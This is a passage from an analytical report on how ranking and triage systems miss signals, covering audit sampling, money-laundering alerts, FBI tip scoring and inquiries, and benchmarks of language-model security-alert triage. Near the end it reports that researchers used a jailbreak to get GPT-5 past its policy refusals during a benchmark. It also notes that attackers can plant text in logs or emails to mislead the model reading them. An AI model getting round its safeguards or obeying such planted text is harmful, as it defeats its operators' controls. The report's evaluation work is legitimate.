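A team is more likely to find missed signals if it samples the ranks where they are concentrated. Suppose eight of the ten discarded signals are among the 10,000 items just below the cut-off. A random sample of 1,000 of those items has a 57% chance of containing at least one signal, compared with 10% for a random 1,000 from the whole discard pile. If the first sample contains no signals, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that there are fewer than about 30 among those 10,000 items.

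The sample provides no information about the other 85,000 items, though. A good ranking should leave few signals there, but those it does leave are the kind the machine cannot detect at all. An attack unlike anything in the training data may score close to zero, and a team that samples only near the cut-off will never see it. The team can easily catch near misses by lowering the cut-off a little, but reaching a signal ranked 80,000th that way would mean reading nearly everything.

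Splitting the sample gives some protection. If a team samples 500 items from each part and finds no signals, that limits the band near the cut-off to about 60 signals and the deeper part to about 510. The second limit is too loose to be reassuring, but over months of sampling the team has some chance of finding a kind of signal it did not know about. It can also search the deeper part without relying on the machine's scores, for example by following up a customer's tip. Another option is to plant known signals and see where the machine ranks them, though this reveals only failures that somebody has thought of.

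### From samples to whole ledgers in financial audit

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) identifies three features of legal document review that make it measurable. The set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so a measured rate can be compared with it directly.

Financial audit has the first feature but often lacks the other two. A fraudulent journal entry may look ordinary, and checking it can require bank confirmations, interviews or evidence that a supplier exists. A single false entry can also matter more than many small mistakes, so the accounts may still be badly wrong even when recall by count is high.

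Auditors traditionally drew a sample of entries, checked each one against invoices and other documents, and extrapolated from the errors they found. This method catches common errors but usually misses rare fraud. A random sample of 60 entries has a 95% chance of containing at least one error if 5% of entries are wrong, but only a 0.6% chance of containing a fraudulent entry if 20 of 200,000 are fraudulent.

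Software can test every entry instead of a sample, for instance by matching each payment to an order and a delivery or by flagging entries posted at odd hours. This removes the risk of missing an entry because it wasn't sampled, but most entries get only an automated check, and a person looks at the exceptions. If a test wrongly flags 2% of 200,000 entries, the auditors have 4,000 exceptions to explain. Auditors who test every entry therefore face the same kind of alert queue as security analysts.

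Machine ranking can also lead auditors to drop the random sample that used to measure errors among ordinary entries. In the hypothetical audit, 197,700 entries fell below the cut-off. If auditors checked a random sample of 60 of those and found nothing, there could still be up to about 9,900 fraudulent or mistaken entries among them. Without a sample, they could not set even this loose limit.

Experiments suggest that auditors also dismiss some of what the software flags. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues varied how often an analytics tool had raised false positives and how consistently supervisors rewarded auditors for scepticism. Frequent false positives made auditors less inclined to pursue a warning, while consistent rewards made them more inclined to do so. The response to false positives resembles the "cry wolf" effect, but it has an additional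 cause specific to audit, because auditors may have to account for the hours they spend on false leads.

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate in its accounts. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist, especially when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Howard's volunteers, by contrast, gave a computer's judgment about a pair of faces the same weight as a person's. Auditors may be warier because they have to justify a correction to a client who disputes it, and citing the system's output is a weak justification.

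Neither experiment tested how much auditors trust the software when it does not flag an entry. No published study appears to have measured how many misstatements remain among the entries that such software does not flag in real audits. Audit firms may not know the number either. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

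*Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It had language models and people check individual lines of legal invoices against billing rules. The best models reached an F-score of 81%, and the best group of people reached 43%. Whitehouse and colleagues work for Onit, which sells software for legal departments. Because the F-score combines recall and precision, it doesn't show how many improper charges people missed. A score of 43% could mean that they caught 30% of the improper charges with a precision of 76%, or 76% of them with a precision of 30%. Checking a charge against a billing rule is also usually easier than detecting fraud, since most of the evidence is on the invoice.

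### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. The software raises an alert when a transaction or pattern crosses a threshold, and staff decide whether to send a suspicious activity report to the authorities. Banks often describe the software's performance by the share of alerts that lead to a report. This share is a kind of precision, but it is based on the judgment of the bank's own staff, and a report is only a suspicion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that the authorities investigated only about 10% of such reports further.

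The other 90% were not necessarily false alarms, since investigators may have lacked time to follow up the reports or may have kept them as background. The figure also does not measure recall, because official statistics count only the reports that banks file, and nobody can count the laundering that neither the bank nor the police noticed. The miss rate of transaction monitoring is therefore unmeasured. Banks usually learn even less about their misses than cancer screening programmes, which at least find out about interval cancers.

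Banks sample transactions below their thresholds, which they call *below-the-line testing*. If staff find suspicious transactions just under a limit of $10,000, the bank can lower the limit. Like any sample taken near a cut-off, the test misses items far below it, and launderers who know roughly where the limits are can stay well below them.

It also covers only transactions that the software has examined. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024, the Department of Justice said that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through one of the main US payment networks. They had no score and raised no alerts, so a sample of closed alerts or near misses would not have included any of them.

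## Case reports and inquiries in intelligence and policing

Police and intelligence agencies publish much less than hospitals or litigation lawyers about how well their triage works. The FBI's tip line is a partial exception, because US federal agencies have to list many of their uses of AI in public inventories. Most other evidence comes from inquiries held after an attack or a wrongful arrest.

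### How the FBI scores tips

The fullest public description of the tip model is in the Department of Justice's inventory for 2023. The FBI has used the model since September 2019. It uses the text of electronic tips and written synopses of phone calls to estimate the probability that each tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life, staff refer it to another agency, or staff open a lead in Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats. The training data came from people who had reviewed earlier tips.

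The score helps set the order of the queue for calls and electronic tips, but social media posts directed to the FBI are so numerous that only those scoring above a threshold go forward for review. The FBI does not appear to have published the threshold, the number of posts it excludes, or the results of any check on those posts.

FBI officials have said that a person assesses every tip, but FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a September 2019 email that raises doubt about this. An FBI computer specialist wrote that two tips in a very small test "would have been closed in the new workflow", and warned colleagues that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this" once the system went live. The FBI redacted how staff had originally marked the two tips, so it is unclear whether they were serious. The specialist also expected the algorithms to save staff from "multiple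 reviews on junk tips". If a low score removes only the second review of a tip, the email and the officials' statement could both be accurate. The MASAI breast-screening trial used low scores this way, to drop the second radiologist.

Like Sandia's alert model, this one learned from reviewers' past decisions and may repeat their mistakes. For phone calls, its score also depends on what the writer of the synopsis includes, so if a caller mentions a rifle and the synopsis leaves it out, the score cannot reflect it. The Washington Examiner reported that by May 2026, AI tools were transcribing the calls, drafting the synopses and comparing them with other open threats. These tools may keep details that a hurried call-taker would have left out, but they may also omit others.

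The FBI's tip centre received over two million calls and electronic tips in the 2025 financial year, according to the Department of Justice's budget request for the bureau. Staff referred more than 6,800 of them as threats to life, or about one in 300. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only threats that someone recognised.

Outsiders have little information for judging the model. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page for 2024 states that the department withheld some information as sensitive to law enforcement. Its next inventory, posted in January 2026, listed 50 FBI uses of AI, but specialists quoted in FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) complained that many entries were vague. By August the bureau had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously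 disclosed* (2026). None of the nine "high-impact" systems that the FBI had disclosed as in operation had completed the required risk-management steps by January, and it is unclear whether the tip model is one of them. A separate review by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the FBI with "important initial steps" in integrating AI, including policies, an ethics council and an inventory. However, no inspector general appears to have published a test of how many serious tips the model ranks too low.

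### Two warnings before Parkland

On 14 February 2018, Nikolas Cruz, a former student, shot and killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two tips about him. David Bowdich, then the bureau's deputy director, told a Senate committee what had happened to each tip (Bowdich, 2018, *Statement of David Bowdich*).

The first tip came by email in September 2017. A man in Mississippi reported that someone with the username "Nikolas Cruz" had written on his YouTube page that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". Tip-line staff thought the tip worth pursuing and sent it to the FBI's office in Jackson, Mississippi. An agent and a local officer interviewed the man, and the agent searched FBI databases and public sources. The agent concluded that nobody could establish who had written the comment, and closed the lead on 11 October.

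The second was a phone call on 5 January 2018, 40 days before the shooting. A close friend of the Cruz family told an operator that Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. The caller feared he might shoot up a school. The operator searched the databases, found the closed lead from Mississippi and consulted her supervisor. They closed the matter without telling any field office.

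Bowdich told senators that the operator and supervisor had discussed that local police already knew, and had judged that the call had no lead value, according to The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting*. It is uncertain what the supervisor heard, because the two gave differing accounts of their conversation, as MPR News' *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018) reports. Better training in recognising threats would help if the supervisor dismissed an explicit warning, but would do little if the operator left the worst details out of her summary. The FBI's preliminary review recommended better records of such conversations, according to the House Oversight Committee. Grassley (2018), who chaired the Senate committee, was still asking about the final review in late August, although FBI staff had told his committee to expect it by mid-June.

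The operator could see both tips, which were more informative together than separately. The first contained a threat but no confirmed identity, and the second came from someone who knew Cruz and could say where he was living. A closed lead can also reassure a reviewer, as a "not malicious" label did in Bono's phishing trial, because it suggests that someone has already looked and found nothing. Bowdich's account does not establish whether the closed lead reassured the operator.

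Time pressure is a possible but doubtful cause. The tip line had more than 160 staff and handled about 1.5 million calls and emails in 2017. If all 160 took tips for 230 days a year, each would have handled about 40 a day, or one every 12 minutes. That pace is demanding, but the operator still searched the databases and consulted a supervisor.

No machine ranking is known to have played a part in either decision, and the FBI introduced its tip model only 20 months after the call. Parkland was a failure of exhaustive review, in which people looked at both warnings and dismissed them. Moving the call up a queue would not have helped, because an operator heard it as it came in. The FBI later added a model that checks tips after the operator's decision, and such a model might have sent the call back for another look. The FBI's immediate remedy was to double the number of supervisory agents who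 review tips taken by other staff.

### Terrorism leads that the FBI had closed

The Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog audit finds ‘weaknesses’ in FBI fight against ‘jihad-inspired’ homegrown terrorists* reports six terrorist attacks in the United States by people who had earlier come to the FBI's attention. In one case, the FBI opened a lead on Nidal Hasan, an army major, in June 2009 and soon closed it after deciding that he posed no threat to national security. That November he carried out the mass shooting at Fort Hood in Texas.

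In 2017, the FBI re-examined counterterrorism *assessments* it had closed between 2014 and 2016. An assessment is the bureau's lowest level of inquiry, and agents can open one without specific evidence of wrongdoing. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020) reports that 6% of the re-examined assessments had deficiencies that warranted further investigation.

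This is one of the few public examples of an agency rechecking cases it had dismissed, although people rather than a machine had dismissed them. The 6% is the share of assessments in which agents had done inadequate work. It is not a miss rate, because most of the people in those assessments may well have been harmless. Finding possible misses is of little use if nobody has the job of following them up. After this review, the FBI left nearly 40% of the deficient assessments without adequate action for 18 months. When the inspector general's staff asked about the delay, the bureau looked at them again and in some instances opened an investigation.

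A 2015 policy required field offices to run certain database checks and interview the people they assessed, but later FBI reviews found that offices had not complied.

The review also ran into a difficulty that lawyers who sample discarded documents do not face. Each closed assessment concerns a person the FBI has decided to leave alone, so an agency that wants to measure its misses thoroughly may have to intrude on many innocent people. The bureau's lawyers advised that running new database checks on everyone, including people whose assessments had been adequate, went beyond the review and could infringe civil liberties. Some field offices ran the checks anyway and reopened some assessments because of new information. The inspector general asked the FBI to determine whether the advice was too restrictive.

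People also change after an assessment closes. Someone who was only watching propaganda in March may be planning an attack by October. An agent can therefore be right to close an assessment, even if the decision looks like a miss in a later inquiry, just as some interval cancers were not visible on the original mammogram.

GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts about 127,000 assessments that the FBI opened and closed from 2018 through 2024. Only about 14% of those the bureau calls Type I/II became investigations. GAO was examining whether agents followed the rules, and found that the FBI relied mainly on staff to report their own violations. The Justice Department also audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years. These checks are designed to catch rule violations, so they might not reveal a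 threat that an agent dismissed while following the rules.

Sampling can uncover mishandled cases without waiting for a disaster. In an audit of how the FBI handled suspected child sexual abuse, the inspector general reviewed a sample of 327 incidents and flagged 42 (13%) for immediate attention, according to Axios' *FBI still failing to properly handle child sex abuse cases, watchdog says* (2024). The problems included a lack of investigation and tips that field offices had not shared with each other. A sample of a few hundred was enough because serious allegations were common in the cases being audited. A sample of the same size from two million general tips would contain about one recognised threat to life.

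### Two cases that involved a machine

Software played a part in the events before Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale murdered Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in London in May 2013. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on the case in November 2014. MI5, the domestic security service, had investigated both men. In December 2012, Adebowale told an extremist abroad in an online exchange that he wanted to kill a soldier. The British agencies learned of this only after the murder. Automated systems at the internet company that hosted the exchange had earlier closed some of his accounts over suspected links to terrorism, but nobody there reviewed them or told the authorities.

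The software flagged accounts but did not rank them. It correctly flagged Adebowale, but the signal was lost because flagged accounts were closed without human review. That made sense for a company that mainly wanted to remove users who broke its rules. Passing every such account to MI5 would have included Adebowale's and an unknown number of others closed by automated systems, many of them perhaps wrongly. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether MI5 would have noticed him among them.

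In 2004, the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, using a ranked list of fingerprint candidates. After the train bombings in Madrid, the FBI searched its database for a print found on a bag of detonators. The software returned 20 candidates and ranked Mayfield fourth. FBI examiners declared a match and agents arrested him, but the Spanish police later identified the print as an Algerian man's.

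Mayfield's case involved a miss as well as a false positive, because the true source was not on the list for examiners to pick. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar and that searching such a large database had made finding a close lookalike more likely. The examiners' error therefore resulted partly from the candidates the machine gave them, although Mayfield's fourth-place ranking gave them no special reason to choose him.

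### What an inquiry cannot count

An inquiry starts with a known attacker and works back to the warnings, which makes each one look more obvious than it did at the time. It seldom counts the similar warnings that staff correctly dismissed. Bowdich estimated that about one call in ten becomes a lead, according to WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018). At that rate, nearly 690,000 of the 765,000 calls in 2017 did not become leads. Nobody has published how many of those calls described guns, threats and a school but concerned someone who never hurt anybody.

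A hypothetical example shows why that number matters. Suppose that five of two million tips in a year concern future mass shooters, and that all five mention both a gun and a threat to kill. If one in 500 of the other tips also mentions both, about 4,000 harmless people fit the same description. An inquiry into any of the five shootings would find that the tip contained both warning signs, but investigators who followed up every such tip would find a future shooter in only about one of every 800 cases.

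The rule might still be a good one. Spread over the FBI's 56 field offices, 4,000 extra inquiries would be about 71 per office per year, which may be worthwhile for a chance to prevent five massacres. But if the signs appeared in one tip in 20, the rule would lead to 100,000 inquiries and overwhelm the agents who had to carry them out. An inquiry that studies only the five cases cannot distinguish these situations, so its recommendations may be right or badly wrong.

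Claims of success also depend on what would have happened without the ranking. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has said that the bureau stopped a planned school massacre in North Carolina because AI helped triage a tip. He may be right, but if the tip was as explicit as the one about Cruz, a person might have recognised it just as well. The ranking made the difference only if the tip would have waited too long in an unranked queue, and the FBI has not published the waiting times needed to check this.

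Inquiries will probably also find tips that a person dismissed more easily than tips that a model filtered out. After the Parkland shooting, FBI staff searched the bureau's holdings and quickly found both tips. If a future attacker wrote to the FBI on social media and the model scored the post below the threshold, a search of reviewed tips would not find it. Investigators would have to know that the filter existed and that someone had kept the posts it removed.

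An inquiry also cannot establish whether a different method of review would have done better, because each case happened under only one. The FBI could test this on old tips. It could run the model on a random sample that includes tips staff closed, and have experienced reviewers judge the same tips without seeing the scores or the earlier decisions. It could also add past warnings that turned out to be serious. The sample would show how often the model and the reviewers disagree, and the added warnings would show how far down the queue the model would have placed each one. According to the 2023 inventory, the bureau has the code and can test it and audit its performance.

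### The nearest experiments

In an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with almost no knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make analysts more prone to automation bias. But Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge and did not assign anyone to a course, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

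The participants were members of the public who received advice on one image at a time. They did not work through a long queue of almost entirely harmless items, and no machine chose which aircraft they saw. The experiment is evidence that people can trust a machine too much in this kind of setting, but it does not estimate how many threats an analyst would miss in a ranked list. Bono's trial is closer to that situation because his participants were working security analysts and the machine had sorted their emails, though a fifth of those emails were malicious.

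No published study appears to give working intelligence analysts the same material both ranked and unranked and count what they miss. Agencies may have run such comparisons in secret. They would have an advantage over a security centre, because their archives contain old cases whose outcomes eventually became known. Analysts who had not worked on those cases could review the original reports, mixed with ordinary ones at close to the real base rate. Half the analysts would use the machine's ranking and half would work without it.

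## How language-model triage differs from earlier systems

Sandia's alert model learned from analysts' past decisions and gives each new alert a probability. A language model can start from written instructions, without any examples from the organization using it. It therefore won't necessarily repeat the analysts' mistakes, though it can make different ones.

In a typical language-model triage system, software gives the model an alert and instructions for judging it. If the model requests more information, such as recent logins by the same account, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then returns a verdict, a score or a ranking, with a written reason. Engineers call a model that chooses its own searches an *agent*.

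Language-model triage adds two ways to miss a signal. An agent may search in the wrong place and never retrieve the evidence of an attack. Reviewers who read the model's summary instead of the item can also overlook a top-ranked signal because the summary left out the detail that mattered.

### Five ways of running one model

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well agents investigate alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a staged attack, through ordinary security software, which raised alerts. The agents received one alert at a time and had to find any further evidence themselves. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

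The researchers ran GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, in five common ways. They then built their own system, AIDA, on the same model. Some of the counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt: a few searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct: each search depends on the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
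| Self-Consistency: majority vote of three ReAct runs | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine: investigate, then criticise and revise | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification: investigate, then answer checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

Each of the five common methods missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and extra computing did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as the direct prompt and missed the most attack alerts. Voting could hardly have helped either, because ReAct caught only 48% of the attack alerts, and if its misses are random, a majority vote across three runs catches slightly fewer than a single run.

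These miss rates are calculated per alert rather than per attack. Two noisy scans of a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and the direct prompt caught 133 of those, so an analyst would still have seen many alerts about the scans. Missing an alert matters more when an attack sets off only one or two, as when the intruder in this test gained higher privileges on a computer.

### Why the agents missed attacks

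Tsegai and colleagues examined the record of every investigation and found three recurring problems. One was that the agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety, although it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

In this test, an empty search provided no useful evidence of whether an alert was an attack. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attack alerts, close to the 18.0% share in the whole test. The agents missed another 391 attack alerts after at least one search had returned records, so better searching would not have prevented every miss.

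Self-review also made decisions less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132. Judging by the counts, Self-Refine caught six fewer attacks after its review and escalated 57 more harmless alerts. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it had.

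None of the methods required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. Dismissal ought to follow a more thorough investigation, because a person may never see a dismissed alert. Four of the five methods instead retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This is partly because agents that found nothing tended to dismiss the alert.

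### What reduced the misses

AIDA divides the work among several agents. One investigates and gives a verdict. Another, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A judge then decides or orders another round of searching. The agents are told that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that they may dismiss an alert only if they have found a harmless explanation or searched thoroughly enough.

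With this design, the share of missed attack alerts fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The debate between agents seems to have contributed little to that fall. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. In the main test, the judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. The lower miss rate therefore probably came from the investigator's instructions and from the way AIDA records evidence, while the judge kept false alarms down.

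The instructions in effect lower the decision threshold. In the bell-curve model, the direct prompt has a d′ of about 3.3. With a threshold low enough to raise as many false alarms as AIDA, it would have caught about 86% of the attack alerts instead of 60%. That gain is about two-thirds of AIDA's improvement, but the estimate is very rough because it rests on one false alarm.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures. The agents did not have this shortcut, but it would have worked because the test contained few of the *benign triggers* that troubled analysts in the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, where the same rule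 fires on attacks and on legitimate activity.

AIDA did far worse on attack alerts that did not come from the web scans. It missed four of those five, including one of the two raised when the intruder gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but a high average can hide poor results on rare kinds of signal, as in the airport-screening game, where players overlooked the rarest items.

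Tsegai and colleagues tuned their instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, which could have inflated the result. They partly addressed this by testing AIDA on a recording of a different attack, in which 20 of 337 alerts (about 6%) were real. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and escalated two harmless alerts. But the recording came from the same family of datasets, so AIDA's performance on another organisation's network is still unknown.

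### From 95% precision to 8%

AIDA escalated 230 alerts, of which 218 were attacks, for a precision of 95%. That figure depends on a test in which nearly one alert in five was real. If one in 1,000 is real, the same machine recall of 0.969 and false positive rate of 1.17% give

precision = (0.001 × 0.969) / (0.001 × 0.969 + 0.999 × 0.0117) ≈ 0.076

or about 8%. The 12 false positives are few enough that chance alone leaves a range of roughly 4.5% to 13%.

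A precision of 8% can still be useful. If 100 of 100,000 alerts were attacks, AIDA would escalate about 97 of them, along with about 1,170 harmless alerts. People could review the escalated alerts in about 106 hours at the pace Erbacher used, 12 alerts an hour, compared with about 8,300 hours for all 100,000. Running the model would cost about $10,900 at the reported 10.9 cents per alert.

Judging the systems by precision alone would wrongly favour the direct prompt. With only one false positive, it would have a precision of about 38% at one attack per 1,000 alerts, but it missed 13 times as many attack alerts as AIDA. AIDA's judge is worth using when attacks are rare. Without its 31 corrections, AIDA's false positive rate would have been 4.2%, and its precision at the same base rate would have been about 2%.

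### A 98% score on a balanced test

Newer models have produced much better headline figures. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two sets of network alerts as part of a benchmark called SIABench. The larger set had 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 classified 98 of the 100 correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96. The smaller set had five real alerts and 30 false ones, and each model caught four of the five real ones.

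Such scores hide large differences in precision when attacks are rare. The last column below combines both sets at an assumed rate of one attack per 1,000 alerts.

| Model | Accuracy on the balanced set | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged, both sets | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 0 of 80 | 2.5% to 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 7 of 80 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 12 of 80 | 0.6% |
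| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 34 of 80 | 0.2% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's precision on the balanced set was 93%. With the same error rates but one attack per 1,000 alerts, its precision would be about 1.2%, slightly above the table's figure for both sets combined. GPT-5's range is wide because 80 harmless alerts are too few to measure a low false positive rate. If its true rate were 3.7%, it would have a 5% chance of classifying all 80 correctly. To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless alerts, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 of them and find no false positives.

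Hit rates are less sensitive to the base rate, because a model that judges each alert separately gets no information about how common attacks are in the test. GPT-5's 96% hit rate on the balanced set is therefore good evidence of how well it detects attacks like those 50. But SIABench gave the models a file of the relevant network traffic, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH had to find the evidence themselves. When Jajodia and colleagues gave the models longer investigations with several questions each, GPT-5 answered every question correctly in only five of 25 cases and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in eight.

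It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between GPT-4.1's 40% miss rate and GPT-5's 4% comes from the newer model and how much from the easier task. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on several open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they tested the five common methods only on GPT-4.1. Newer models may no longer treat a search that finds nothing as reassuring, and rerunning ALERT-BENCH with one of them would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

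In SIABench, GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to make sure it completed every task. A security team needs a rule for alerts that a model refuses to assess, and the safest is to send them to a person.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model triage on alerts from working security centres, and its results show that laboratory figures may be optimistic. It compared a single agent with a team of specialised agents that had the same search tools. The reported false positive rate was 24.9% for the single agent and 14.2% for the team. At one attack per 1,000 alerts, even the lower rate, taken at face value, would mean that fewer than 1% of flagged alerts were attacks.

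The figure is hard to interpret, though. Wei and colleagues define it as a rate "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Read literally, that describes misses, alerts the system wrongly closed. They list recall among their measures but report no value for it. A buyer would want both figures before relying on the system to close alerts. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

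### What a written reason does to the reviewer

A conventional ranking gives the reviewer a number, while a language model can also give a fluent argument. In Bono's phishing trial, the wrong verdicts that misled analysts came with explanations, but the trial did not test the effects of the verdicts and the explanations separately. Other experiments have done so with different tasks.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people notice wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

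*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, from questions in the LSAT, the US law-school admission test:

| Support shown | Followed correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| AI answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
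| AI answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers did worse than the AI would have done alone, while those who also read a language model's explanations did better.

One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. An analyst cannot do that if the explanation omits the decisive log entry. The AI was also wrong on 40% of the questions, which gave people good reason to check. Only seven of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA closed were attacks, so an analyst reviewing them would have little reason to suspect any particular one.

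Showing people probabilities made them rely less on both correct and incorrect answers, and they answered no more questions correctly. They seem to have raised their threshold for relying on an answer without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The stated probability may also be wrong. Tsegai and colleagues give an example in which AIDA's investigator flagged seven successful logins to one mailbox within three minutes as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The logins were harmless and the judge overruled the investigator, but a queue sorted by that confidence would have put the alert near the top.

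Earlier research on explanations is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers. But studies cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that few people inspect the evidence behind a link. Quoting the log beside the verdict may therefore help reviewers more than linking to it.

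### What summaries leave out

A summary may be riskier than an explanation because the reviewer may never look at the original item. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarize the notes from 50 closed incidents at Google. Fifteen of the company's security analysts then read the notes and compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time.

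In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They found that the model omitted important details in 35% of comparisons, rising to 62% for malware. One model summary implied that malware had never run, when its first stage had. Another did not mention that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key.

The human summaries often left things out too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts said the model's summary included relevant details, many of which were missing from the human one. The summaries differed more clearly in accuracy, with analysts finding factual errors in the model's version in 42% of comparisons and in the human version in 4%. Some errors were inventions, such as a claim that a project owner was working to improve security.

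Summaries that analysts had edited did much better. When two other analysts compared them with the human-only versions, they preferred the edited summaries 77% of the time and the human-only ones 11%. The editors had the full notes and instructions to correct the draft, while a reviewer who reads summaries to avoid reading the originals has neither.

The study did not test whether people miss attacks after reading a poor summary, but the effect on end-to-end recall is easy to calculate. Suppose that the machine places 95% of signals above the cut-off, its summaries preserve the decisive detail for 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 85% of the signals whose detail survives. If they recognise none of the others, people catch

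0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.73

of all signals, instead of 0.81 with complete summaries. Sampling the discard pile would not reveal this loss, because the affected items are all above the cut-off.

### Unstable scores and shared blind spots

Language models may score the same item differently from one run to the next, even with settings meant to make their output repeatable, whereas a conventional model normally gives it the same score. Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each investigation three times under identical conditions. Results varied somewhat, especially for GPT-4o on the harder tasks. The models did not always use the same commands, and one wrong command could ruin the rest of the investigation.

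Both models are now old, and these were investigations rather than triage decisions. But if the same happens in a queue, an alert near the cut-off may reach a person in one run and not in the next. A team can estimate how often this happens by running a few hundred alerts twice and counting the verdicts that change.

Replacing the model can matter far more. With AIDA's instructions and procedure unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B caught 9% of the attack alerts in the 300-alert subset, while Gemma4 31B caught all of them but had a precision of only 64%. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on both recall and precision, although it is much smaller than some models that did worse. Customers therefore have to measure recall and false positives again when a vendor changes the model behind a product.

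The order in which a model sees alerts may also affect how it ranks them. ALERT-BENCH and SIABench presented one alert at a time, so neither could detect this effect. A system that asks a model to rank 50 alerts together is more at risk, because earlier research, as Tsegai and colleagues note, has found that a model's judgements are sensitive to the surrounding context. Shuffling the 50 alerts and ranking them again would show how many cross the cut-off when only their order has changed.

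Attackers may also put text in an email or log entry to mislead the model that reads it.

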